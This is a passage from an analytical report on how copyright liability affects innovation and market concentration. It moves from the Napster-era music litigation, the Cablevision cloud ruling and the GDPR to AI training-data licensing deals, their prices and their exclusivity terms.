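- **Licensing.** The labels and Napster had discussed a deal in which Napster would make an upfront payment and then pay a monthly fee for each user. After they won in court, the labels had less reason to compromise.
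- **Magic.** By attacking new services and neglecting their customers, the labels damaged people's attachment to music.

Interviewees also described how the labels used the threat of damages in negotiations. One founder said the labels would not license a service until it had plenty of users, and then demanded payment for the infringement in the meantime. The longer the talks took, the more the labels could ask for. After the labels sued another company, it let them name their price, but they told it to close instead. A senior label official admitted that the labels had crippled companies by demanding unaffordable advances and guarantees.

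Some of the labels' reasons for resisting had little to do with copyright law. The labels thought of record shops as their customers, and executives' bonuses depended on CD sales. Some labels couldn't tell from their old contracts who owned the online rights to a recording. A label that wanted to license its catalogue could therefore be unsure whether it had the right to do so, a problem publishers now have with AI training rights.

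In a reply to his critics, also called *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier says he sent all 31 people the quotations he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small changes, and the law review that published the study checked the other three against recordings. These checks show that he quoted people accurately, but not that they remembered correctly or understood why their companies had failed. Most were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and a founder whose company collapsed has an obvious reason to blame the labels. The label officials are more credible where they admit to behaviour that reflects badly on their own side.

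Napster's management also deserves some of the blame. Joseph Menn, a journalist who wrote a history of the company, told The Register (2003) that he had found five occasions when Napster could have become legitimate. He thought greed and ego got in the way.

It is hard to accept Carrier's description of the Napster decision as an ideal setting for a natural experiment, because the injunction came four months after the technology stock market peaked. Total American venture investment fell by about four fifths between 2000 and 2003, so a digital music company would have struggled to raise money in those years even if Napster had won. Separating the effect of the decision from that of the downturn would require comparing music companies with internet businesses that lost the same investors but had no copyright problem, and interviews can't provide that comparison.

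Google also had an interest in the subject. It helped pay for the research, according to *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012), while it was fighting a lawsuit over videos on YouTube. On Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, a review of Carrier's article puts the possible damages in that case at $24 billion for 160,000 works. The funding is a reason to be cautious about the study's emphasis, though the label officials had no evident reason to help Google.

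### The recording industry's reply

Steven Marks, then the RIAA's general counsel, answered Carrier in the same law review. In *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth*, he argues that the years after Napster were a success. There were more than 500 digital music services by 2013, ten times as many as a decade before. Digital revenue in the United States had grown from less than $200 million to more than $4 billion in nine years. Almost 60 percent of the industry's revenue was now digital, a larger share than in other media industries.

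Marks also disputes the claim about investment. Before the *Grokster* ruling, a group of venture capitalists warned that a decision against the company would deter investors. Yet the media and entertainment sector's share of venture capital grew from 4.6 percent before the ruling to 7.1 percent afterwards. Investors put more than $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012.

These figures rule out the idea that copyright enforcement permanently destroyed digital music, but they are much less useful for testing whether there was a "lost decade". As Carrier points out, the media and entertainment category includes television sets, games, sports facilities and online news, so it could have grown without a single new music company. The data for that category also start just before *Grokster*, four or five years after the Napster injunction. If Napster's defeat had already driven investors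 away, the later growth could be a recovery from a low level. The $1 billion is for music, but it comes at the very end of the period.

If the $4 billion in digital revenue was almost 60 percent of the total, the whole industry earned roughly $7 billion in the United States in 2012, about half as much as in 1999. Much of the growth in digital sales replaced CD sales. The increase also started from 2003, when Apple opened its store, which is consistent with Carrier's account that in the first few years the labels had closed the popular services and had nothing good to replace them.

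Marks and Carrier also disagree about what would have happened if Napster had won. Marks sees no reason why a company that had just won the right to use music for free would have offered to pay for it. Carrier says people from all three groups he interviewed expected a Napster victory to force the labels and the technology companies into a deal.

Carrier's view has some historical support, though not quite for the reason he gives. Congress created the statutory licences for piano rolls and cable television after the copyright owners had lost in court. If Napster had won, Congress might have created a similar licence, because the labels would have had a strong case for payment and Congress would have had to consider Napster's millions of users.

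### Which rules would have worked better

Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that copyright affects innovation but thinks the study does little to show which copyright rules would work better (Picker, in *Copyright and Innovation*). He considers three rules that lawmakers could change: how long copyright lasts, who is liable for other people's infringement, and whether the law provides a statutory licence.

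A shorter copyright term would have made little difference to Napster, Picker argues, because its young users wanted new music. Few people would have cared about it if it had offered only songs at least 29 years old. AI developers are in a somewhat better position, as the Common Pile experiments showed, because a model can learn a good deal of language from old books, though not much about recent events.

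The other two rules, a safe harbour and a statutory licence, require different things of a newcomer. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as removing infringing files when the owner complains. The company needs no permission and pays nothing, however valuable the music is. Under a statutory licence, it pays a price usually related in some way to the value of the works. Picker would want Carrier to explain how he would weigh the owners' losses against the benefit of new services, and a study based on interviews about one lawsuit can't settle that.

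Carrier proposes something more modest than a new statute, and would start by reducing statutory damages and the personal liability of founders and investors. He distrusts rules that ask whether a company acted reasonably, because labels could use any vagueness to prolong a lawsuit until a start-up ran out of money. One label executive told him that he would always defend the most aggressive reading of his own rights where the law was unclear.

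This matters for AI because fair use is a vague standard, and even a developer that wins on all four factors must first pay for years of litigation. Limiting statutory damages would not reduce those legal fees, but it would lower the worst-case loss, and so make investors less nervous, without deciding whether training is lawful.

### Concentration among labels and services

Neither Carrier nor Marks measures market concentration. The table combines what is known about the number of companies and the position of the largest service. The shares for Apple and Spotify are approximate.

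| | Major labels | Licensed services | Largest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2001 | 5 | None selling a broad range of downloads | – |
| End of 2003 | 5 | At least 5 download stores in the US | – |
| Around 2012 | 3, after two mergers | More than 500 | Apple, with about two thirds of US downloads |
| Recent years | 3 | – | Spotify, with about a third of the world's paying subscribers |

The record labels have become more concentrated. In 2003 the five majors owned the recordings behind more than 80 percent of the music sold in the United States. If they had split 80 percent equally, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would have been at least 1,280. Sony and BMG combined their record businesses in 2004, and Universal bought EMI's in 2012, which left three majors. If those three split the same 80 percent equally, the HHI would be at least 2,133. Today's figure depends on how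 one counts independent music that the majors distribute, but even if their combined share were 70 percent, the HHI would be at least 1,633.

Liability does not explain the mergers among record labels. The labels were the plaintiffs, and they merged while file sharing, which their lawsuits were meant to stop, was helping to reduce their sales. In the comparison with AI, the labels correspond to the publishers who sell training data, and the music services correspond to the AI developers.

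Around 2012, customers could choose from hundreds of digital music services, but Apple's share of downloads alone contributed more than 4,400 points to the HHI, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Streaming has been less concentrated. Spotify's one-third share contributes about 1,100 points, and if Apple, Amazon, YouTube and the Chinese company Tencent each have 10 to 15 percent, the HHI for streaming is between 1,500 and 2,000.

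Apple, Amazon, Google (which owns YouTube) and Tencent all have larger businesses to support their music services, as Xiyin Tang's argument about conglomerates would predict. The obvious exception is Spotify, which began without a large technology company behind it or a catalogue of its own and still overtook Apple.

We can't tell from these shares how concentrated the market would have been without the lawsuits. In *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation*, Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, contrasts music with search engines and social networks, which many companies, including Lycos, AltaVista, Friendster and MySpace, entered without needing anyone's permission. But Google came to dominate search, and Facebook did much the same in social networking, so free entry did not prevent concentration. Apple might have dominated downloads even if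 Napster had won, since it made the most popular music player.

Masnick also cites the 2008 *Cablevision* case, in which a cable company defeated the television studios. Investment in cloud computing rose afterward. Unlike the Napster story, this example at least has figures for a similar market outside the United States.

The history of digital music therefore supports a narrower claim than Carrier's. Liability clearly removed particular companies, especially independent ones that became popular before they had licences, and it probably delayed good legal services by a few years. It is much harder to show that liability determined how many large services exist today.

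### How far the analogy with AI holds

MP3.com's case resembles the AI litigation more than the others do. The company made the copies itself, from discs it had bought, and believed it had a defence. A single trial judge, Rakoff, rejected the defence and chose the damages from a very wide range. At his rate of $25,000 per work, the 482,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement would have cost Anthropic about $12 billion, eight times what it paid. Rakoff wanted to deter other internet companies, and a judge who thinks AI developers are copying first and planning to settle later could have the same aim.

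Several of Carrier's interviewees had designed their services to comply with the Napster ruling, but the labels sued or threatened them anyway. The same could happen to an AI start-up that buys and scans its books, as Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* allows. Investors know that another judge might follow Chhabria instead.

Copyright owners can also refuse to license, as the labels did, but this power was much greater in music than it is in general-purpose AI. A music service without one of the five major labels lacked a large part of what its customers wanted, which is one reason Pressplay and MusicNet did so badly. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can do without almost any single publisher. The power to refuse is stronger in narrower markets, such as legal research, where Ross needed Westlaw's content. It is strongest in music, where the labels now license AI music generators.

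The legal position is different too, because Napster gave people the works themselves. Someone who downloaded a song had no need to buy it, and the company had no substantial business apart from this copying, so Patel could rule within eight months of the labels' lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling on fair use almost three years later. A language model rarely repeats a whole article, and people use it for many things unrelated to newspapers. Fetching news pages to answer questions is closer to what Napster did, and a court could forbid that without shutting down the model.

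The balance of wealth between defendants and copyright owners has also reversed since Napster and MP3.com, then young companies, faced the world's largest record labels. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, about twice what the US record industry earned in 2012. Anthropic paid more than eleven times as much in *Bartz* as MP3.com had paid the five labels, and it is still independent. Google, which could afford to fight a $24 billion claim over YouTube, is the better comparison for a frontier developer.

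Small AI developers, however, are in much the same position as the music start-ups were. They can't pay a large judgment, and their investors may remember that record labels sued Hummer Winblad for funding Napster. A record label's parent company bought MP3.com, but few publishers could afford a promising AI developer, so one that lost in court or ran out of money would probably be sold to a larger technology company.

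## Investment and concentration after other changes in copyright and data law

Carrier's interviews and the suits against Napster's investors suggest that liability frightens investors, but we can't tell from them how much money it keeps out of a market. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing places where the law changed with places where it didn't. Two changes have produced useful data: the 2008 *Cablevision* ruling, which Masnick contrasts with the Napster case, and the privacy law the European Union began enforcing in 2018.

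### The Cablevision ruling

Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, planned a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in a box under the television. Film studios and television channels sued, and a trial judge ruled for them in March 2007. The Second Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August 2008. It held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the recording, and that playing it back to that one customer was not a public performance. The ruling helped any company that stored files for its customers, since some of those files were bound to contain copyrighted works.

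Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, used the ruling to test how copyright affects investment in new companies. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in an outcome where the law changed and subtracts the change over the same period where it did not. The result is the effect of the law, provided that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places.

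They identified 243 cloud computing companies that had raised venture capital, mostly by searching a commercial database for business descriptions containing the word "cloud". To account for general booms and slumps in technology funding, they calculated these companies' share of all venture investment in information technology for each quarter from 2006 to 2010. That share rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percent in the United States after the ruling, and from 1.2 to 1.8 percent in the EU. The difference between the two increases amounted to about $730 million in extra investment in American companies over two and a half years, or $728 million after controlling for economic growth and the spread of broadband.

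Other methods gave larger estimates. American cloud companies raised $1,310 million in the ten quarters before the ruling and $1,847 million in the ten quarters after it, so we can also calculate what each estimate implies would have happened without the ruling.

| Method, with controls | Extra US investment | Implied investment without the ruling | Change from the previous ten quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
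| Average share of IT funding | $728 million | $1,119 million | −15% |
| Median share of IT funding | $904 million | $943 million | −28% |
| Dollars invested | $1,268 million | $579 million | −56% |

All three estimates exceed the actual increase of $537 million. This is possible because Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling and technology funding slumped, so cloud funding might have fallen without the ruling. Lerner and Rafert's figures imply that venture investment in American information technology fell by roughly 30 percent between the two periods. The two smaller estimates are consistent with that decline. The largest is harder to believe, because it implies that without the ruling, cloud funding would have fallen almost twice as fast as the rest of the sector just as businesses were starting to buy cloud services.

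### How well the result holds up

Lerner and Rafert checked the result in several ways. The shares of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2 to 1.4 percent more than expected on the day of the ruling and the day after, which suggests that it surprised investors. In New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where Second Circuit rulings bind the lower courts, the odds that a venture deal involved a cloud company roughly doubled compared with the rest of the country. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, chose New York because of the ruling. It lost at the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt that year, so the favourable appeals court decision did not give its investors lasting protection.

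Another check used internet companies in general, which the ruling should not have affected. Their share of American technology funding fell by about 8 percentage points relative to their share in Europe, a drop on the border of statistical significance. A general American internet boom therefore can't explain the result. But American and European funding patterns were evidently diverging for other reasons too, which weakens the assumption that they would otherwise have moved in parallel.

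Lerner and Rafert also expected the ruling to help companies that rent out storage and computing more than companies that sell ready-made software online. They found a statistically significant effect of 1.2 percentage points for the first group and no significant effect for the second. But the estimate for software companies was only slightly smaller, at 0.9 points, and missed significance because it was less precise, so the results support the prediction less strongly than they appear to.

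The European comparison group is very small. EU cloud companies raised $89 million in the ten quarters after the ruling, and $34 million of that came in a single quarter. Searching for the word "cloud" may also have favoured companies that raised money after the term became fashionable. That would bias the estimate upwards if the term caught on faster in the United States.

### The French and German rulings

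Courts in France and Germany were less favourable to similar services. In November 2008 a Paris court ordered Wizzgo, an online television recorder, to pay more than €440,000, and other French services of the same kind shut down. German courts went back and forth for years over two recorders, Shift.tv and Save.tv. In 2011 an appeals court accepted that Save.tv's users made their own copies, but the company still needed a licence to retransmit the programmes. The broadcasters' collecting society had refused to give it one.

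According to Lerner and Rafert, these rulings reduced investment in French cloud companies by about $2 million a quarter and in German ones by about $500,000, relative to the rest of the EU. Investment grew more slowly than elsewhere but could not have fallen, because their database shows no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before the rulings. In Germany, all the investment recorded by the end of 2010 came in one quarter and amounted to $5.5 million. One more deal could have changed the result, so the American evidence deserves much more weight.

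A technology trade association paid for part of Lerner and Rafert's research, and its members had an obvious interest in the answer. Lerner and Rafert concede that they can't assess whether society gained, because they couldn't observe investment by large corporations or the long-run effect on film and television production.

The missing corporate investment matters even more for market concentration, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google built their cloud businesses mostly with their own money. They now hold well over half of the world market for rented computing and storage, and Lerner and Rafert found their clearest effect in that same market. The ruling may well have brought in more start-ups, but the three companies still came to dominate the market.

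### Privacy law and website technology

The direct measure of concentration comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and similar services. When someone opens a web page, the browser also contacts these vendors, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

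Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. The sites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, even though fewer sites used its main products than before. The HHI for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, equivalent to a drop from about 68 equal firms to 58. Excluding Google and Facebook, the HHI fell slightly.

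The table shows the changes from the level just before enforcement.

| | Vendors per site, after 1 week | HHI, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | HHI, after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | +17% | 0% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | −6% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | +5% | −2% |
| Visitor statistics | −11% | +6% | −2% | 0% |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −3% | −4% |

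By December the effect had disappeared except in advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology to do their work. Websites may have concluded that they had been too cautious in May.

The effect may also have lasted but been hidden by general growth. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because even sites outside Europe changed how they treated European visitors. They trust their estimates for the first week much more than those for December, because the number of vendors per site had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the law took effect.

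Later work supports a longer-lasting effect on the number of vendors. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026) compared 294 online publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but publishers subject to the law ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or about 15 percent fewer, than they would have had without it.

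That comparison may understate the effect. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than 110,000 websites, found that sites the law did not cover also reduced their use of outside vendors. If Miller and colleagues' control group did the same, the true reduction was larger than 15 percent. Peukert and colleagues also confirmed that concentration increased. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics.

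### Privacy law and investment

The GDPR seems to have reduced investment in start-ups as well. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in Europe with those in the United States and the rest of the world. The number of deals and the amounts raised fell in Europe after May 2018, especially for newer companies and those that relied on data. INFORMS, the paper's publisher, puts the fall in monthly deals at 26.1 percent relative to the United States.

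This comparison can overstate Europe's loss, the opposite of the problem with Miller and colleagues' comparison. If an investor moves $10 million from a European company to an American one, Europe loses $10 million but the gap between the two regions grows by $20 million. The data also end less than a year after enforcement began, when some investors may only have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be. The double counting isn't a problem for the *Cablevision* estimate, because European cloud companies had too little money to lose.

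In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jin and Wagman, with Leccese and other colleagues, added a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. They found a 19.2 percent relative fall in funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones. The law may therefore have changed who invested in European companies as well as how much those companies raised. American investors became less willing to back a European company without a local partner. This matters for AI because a developer that needs billions of dollars can rarely raise them in one country.

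The evidence closest to AI comes from patents. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) examined AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, companies with more exposure to European markets applied for more patents on methods that save data and fewer on methods that need a lot of it, according to VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025). This supports Abbott and Marar's expectation that developers will find ways to need less data. But overall AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen, and established firms strengthened their position. Their share of AI patents was already growing during the 2010s, so the GDPR probably explains only part of their stronger position.

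### Applying the results to frontier AI

The *Cablevision* ruling made the law both clearer and more favourable to technology companies, so Lerner and Rafert's study can't separate the value of legal certainty from the value of winning. A court that set a definite but high price for training data would provide only the certainty. Comparing France, where technology companies clearly lost, with Germany, where litigation left the law unclear, would have been useful, but both countries had too few cloud start-ups.

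The amounts are also small by the standards of frontier AI. In the entry model, a frontier developer needs $15 billion to enter, and $728 million is about 5 percent of that. The same money would fund seven smaller developers at $100 million each. A ruling with an effect of this size could noticeably increase the number of small and specialised developers without adding a frontier developer.

Investors in AI have also behaved differently from the investors in Carrier's study. Axios' *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* (2023) described venture capitalists investing heavily in AI start-ups, especially those building the underlying models, while copyright owners were already suing. Investors will evidently accept a serious legal risk when the possible profit is large enough. Some may have stayed away or invested less because of the risk, but nobody has found a comparison group that would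 show how much.

The privacy studies qualify what the entry model implies about royalties. GDPR fines, like royalties, rise with a company's revenue, yet concentration still increased. One likely reason is that compliance work, such as auditing data and rewriting contracts, is largely a fixed cost. A 5 percent royalty could also increase concentration if every developer also had to document billions of works.

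Customers can add to the pressure on small suppliers. Johnson and colleagues found about the same increase in concentration whether or not a site used a tool for privacy notices and consent, which suggests that websites, rather than their visitors, favoured the large vendors. A business choosing an AI supplier could similarly prefer a developer that can afford to cover its customers' legal losses. This effect might last longer in copyright than it did in privacy. European regulators had limited budgets and took more than two years to fine anyone in the industry, whereas copyright owners can sue directly and have a financial reason to do so.

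## Who buys training data, at what price and on what terms

Licensing deals are more direct evidence than privacy law of who can pay for training data. Peukert predicted in ProMarket that only a few large AI companies would be able to buy good data. Developers have now signed enough licences with publishers, image libraries and record labels to test that prediction against their purchases.

### The main deals

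The table lists the best-known deals and a few others that show the range of prices. Most of the details come from *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that the public relations trade site Everything-PR updated on 26 November, and from *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025), which documents 24 deals. Most of the prices come from press reports that at least one party has not confirmed. "Live" means that the developer can fetch the material to answer a user's question. A dash means that the term is not public.

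| Buyer | Seller and content | Signed | Reported price | Length | Exclusive | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Axel Springer, news | Dec 2023 | About $13 million a year | 3 years | No | Both |
| OpenAI | News Corp, news | May 2024 | At least $250 million, partly in credits | 5 years | Disputed | Both |
| OpenAI | Reddit, users' posts | May 2024 | – | – | No | Live at least |
| OpenAI | Disney, characters | Dec 2025 | Disney to invest $1 billion | 3 years, ended early | First year | Users' videos |
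| Google | Reddit, users' posts | Feb 2024 | About $60 million a year | – | No | Both |
| Amazon | *The New York Times*, news and recipes | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | – | No | Both |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins, non-fiction books | Nov 2024 | $5,000 a title | 3 years | No | Training |
| Meta | CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and others | Dec 2025 | – | Several years | No | Live; reports differ on training |
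| Meta | News Corp, news | Mar 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | No | Both |
| Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Shutterstock, images and video | 2021–24 | $25–30 million a deal | Several years | No | Training |
| Unnamed | Freepik, 200 million images | 2024 | About $6 million | – | No | Training |
| Udio | Universal and Warner, music | Late 2025 | – | – | No | Training |
| Suno | Warner, music | Nov 2025 | – | – | No | Training |
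| Anthropic | Associated Press, election results | Nov 2026, unconfirmed | – | – | No | Live |

The Disney deal has ended. It would have let people put more than 200 Disney characters into videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the partnership ended before Disney had paid the $1 billion it was to invest, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews' *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026). However, the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) treats the investment as complete. Axel Springer's three-year deal expires in December 2026.

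The music entries are also less certain than they look. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a 2024 licence from Universal and Warner to Suno, a music generator, but both labels sued Suno that June. Warner settled and granted Suno a licence in November 2025.

Prices differ widely between kinds of work. Freepik received 2 to 4 cents an image. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also report €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of unpublished video. At those rates, a million tracks would cost at most €2 million, and 100,000 hours of video $6 million to $24 million. A small developer of music or video generators could raise that much.

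Books are much more expensive. Licensing as many as the *Bartz* settlement covers would cost $2.4 billion for three years at the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each, which is between 200 and 1,000 times the estimated cost of scanning them. A large library should cost less than that, because the deal covers only some of HarperCollins's non-fiction and Microsoft is unlikely to pay $5,000 for an average out-of-print book. Still, the comparison shows that a developer would pay far more for books if it needed permission to use them than if it only needed copies.

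### Counting the buyers

Everything-PR's tables have 45 entries and 11 named buyers. OpenAI is the buyer in 24, Google in six, Amazon in three, and Meta and Microsoft in two each. Those five companies account for 82 percent of the entries. The other buyers are Apple, Anthropic, the search company Perplexity, the data company Snowflake and two start-ups, ProRata and Bria.

OpenAI's lead depends on counting each entry once. One of Google's six entries is a pilot programme that pays more than 400 publications, and counting each publication separately would make Google by far the largest buyer.

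OpenAI's share is smaller in trackers that cover more kinds of content. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), published in former licensing executive Rob Kelly's newsletter Media and the Machine, listed 91 public deals by June. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, and the three companies together had somewhat more than half. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier set of 73 deals. OpenAI also had 24 of these, followed by Google with six and Perplexity with three, while eight had unnamed buyers.

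The total value of those 73 deals is harder to establish because 57 have no public price. The other 16 total $677.3 million, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp makes up more than a third of that. Anthropic's *Bartz* settlement was more than twice the value of those 16 deals combined.

Several of the priced deals have a reported annual rate. OpenAI's deals total $92 million to $97 million a year, including at least $16 million for the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc. Google pays Reddit about $60 million, Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million and Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million. These payments give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,000, the same concentration as if a little over three buyers split the spending equally. Snowflake's deals with 17 publishers, each reportedly worth six figures, would add less than $17 million and barely change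 the index.

Undisclosed deals could change this picture a lot. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there might be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals in June 2026. This is one person's guess, but public counts clearly miss some deals. Amazon said that more than 200 outlets supplied its Alexa+ assistant, yet Digiday found only a few of them in a public tracker. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the agreement became known because the publisher's departing chief executive mentioned it at a staff meeting. A wider count in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) found about 280 deals as of April 2026.

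The public record probably overstates OpenAI's share of deals. Kelly thinks that OpenAI publicises its deals partly to show media companies that it will work with them, while a smaller developer may not want to attract the attention of other copyright owners. Deals with large, well-known sellers are also more likely to make the news. It is less clear how the record skews estimates of the money spent, since some of the largest contracts may be secret too.

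Most known buyers outside the largest companies either make specialised generators or use licensed text to answer questions. In the first group, Udio and Suno have music licences, and all three major labels licensed another music start-up, Klay, to train its models. ElevenLabs, known for synthetic voices, and Music.AI signed deals worth $10 million for songs from SourceAudio, and the video companies Runway and Pika bought footage. In the second group, Perplexity has deals with publishers, and the French developer Mistral signed one with the news agency AFP in January 2025.

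The clearest evidence against Peukert's prediction would be a general-purpose newcomer that bought most of its training text, but none is known. The large developers didn't buy most of theirs either. Anthropic reached the frontier without any public deal with a news publisher. Its first such deal, with the Associated Press, is known only from two unnamed people who spoke to Adweek. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the company's earlier approach as a bet on fair use. So far, rich developers have used licences to add to free data, and licences have not been a condition of entry.

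If courts made such licences compulsory, OpenAI's known annual payments would add less than 1 percent to the $15 billion a frontier developer spends in the entry model. The same payments would nearly double a smaller developer's $100 million entry cost and leave two firms in that tier instead of four. A smaller developer wouldn't need everything OpenAI bought, but even the price Amazon pays for one newspaper would push out the fourth firm.

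### Terms that could shut out rivals

Exclusive licences are rare. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only three of their 24 deals as exclusive, and two of those are investments in data companies rather than licences. The third is OpenAI's deal with News Corp. News Corp has since licensed its journalism to Meta and announced a deal with Apple, so any exclusivity must have been narrow or short. OpenAI's rights to Disney's characters were to be exclusive for one year, according to Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive at the time.

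The Associated Press has licensed content to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Digiday), and Kelly counts seven deals for Shutterstock. A buyer that wanted exclusive rights to an archive would have to pay enough to replace the seller's income from all the other buyers.

A non-exclusive licence can still be unavailable to a newcomer. *The New York Times* licenses its content to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Reddit licenses its data to Google and OpenAI and is suing Anthropic and Perplexity. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI companies to pay and would otherwise sue them. A rich defendant can respond by raising its offer, but a start-up may be unable to afford either the licence or the lawsuit.

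A most-favoured clause could shut out small buyers less visibly. It guarantees one party terms at least as good as any the other party later gives someone else. If Reddit had promised Google that nobody would pay less, it could not sell a start-up the same access for $1 million without cutting Google's price from $60 million to $1 million. Neither tracker records such a clause, but nearly all the contracts are confidential. These clauses are common in music, and Sony's leaked 2011 contract with Spotify had one in Sony's favour.

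Large developers can also pay with things that newcomers don't have. News Corp receives part of its fee as credits for using OpenAI's models. Village Media, a Canadian publisher, gets funding, credits and technical support but no reported cash fee. OpenAI only has to supply computing power to honour the credits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that publishers become harder for rivals to win over once they have built OpenAI's models into their own systems.

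AI developers can also compensate data owners by sending them customers. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an interview with Kelly, describes a button that lets ChatGPT users request a quote from a business on Yelp. Kelly expects *The New York Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions and games inside the chatbot's answers. If each user is equally likely to subscribe, a chatbot with 500 million users can offer a newspaper 100 times as many subscribers as one with 5 million.

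A company with little cash can pay for licences in shares, as Spotify did with the record labels. Getty Images owns a minority stake in Bria, whose image models it helped to train (Digiday). Paying in shares helps start-ups enter the market, but it also gives copyright owners an interest in which developers succeed.

An investment in a data supplier may exclude rivals more effectively than a clause in a licence. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which labels and prepares training data for developers. Meta's competitors then had to either show their training plans to a company Meta partly owned or find another supplier.

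Settlements can also turn defendants into licensees. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the case in May 2026 with a commercial agreement that included use of OpenAI's products. Universal and Warner sued Udio before licensing their music to it. The Udio deals show that a small company can survive a lawsuit by agreeing to the copyright owner's terms, but those terms may change its product. After settling with Universal, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made.

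### Marketplaces and collective licences

Small buyers have more options than they did in 2024. Brookings counts more than a dozen intermediaries, including TollBit and ScalePost, that help publishers detect AI crawlers and charge them for access. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, lets its customers charge AI crawlers per visit. Microsoft runs a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for using their content.

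The most promising scheme for newcomers is the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL. It sells one licence covering all its members' works and ties the fee to the buyer's revenue. Doug Leeds, its co-founder, said this "allows for entrants", because a company that earns little pays little (Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo became the first buyer in November 2026, at an undisclosed price. An earlier version of the plan included minimum payments, according to Digiday. A minimum acts as a fixed cost for any company whose revenue-based fee would fall below it, so its size matters as much as the percentage.

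Guaglione also cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. In the entry model, a 15 percent royalty leaves all four firms in each tier, while a 35 percent royalty removes one from each.

Other deals split revenue. Bria shares half its revenue from licensed news with publishers, under an optional deal covering about 2,200 members of the News/Media Alliance, a trade association. ProRata, which runs an answer engine, also promises publishers 50 percent, but Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had not yet paid them. These terms are affordable for start-ups but unattractive to a publisher that can get $50 million a year from Meta.

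These schemes help application companies more than developers of new models. Yahoo bought its licence for Scout, an answer engine whose main model is Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Bria's news deal and Snowflake's contracts likewise supply text for answering business users' questions. The Copyright Clearance Center offers a training licence, but nobody has yet assembled enough text this way to train a frontier model.

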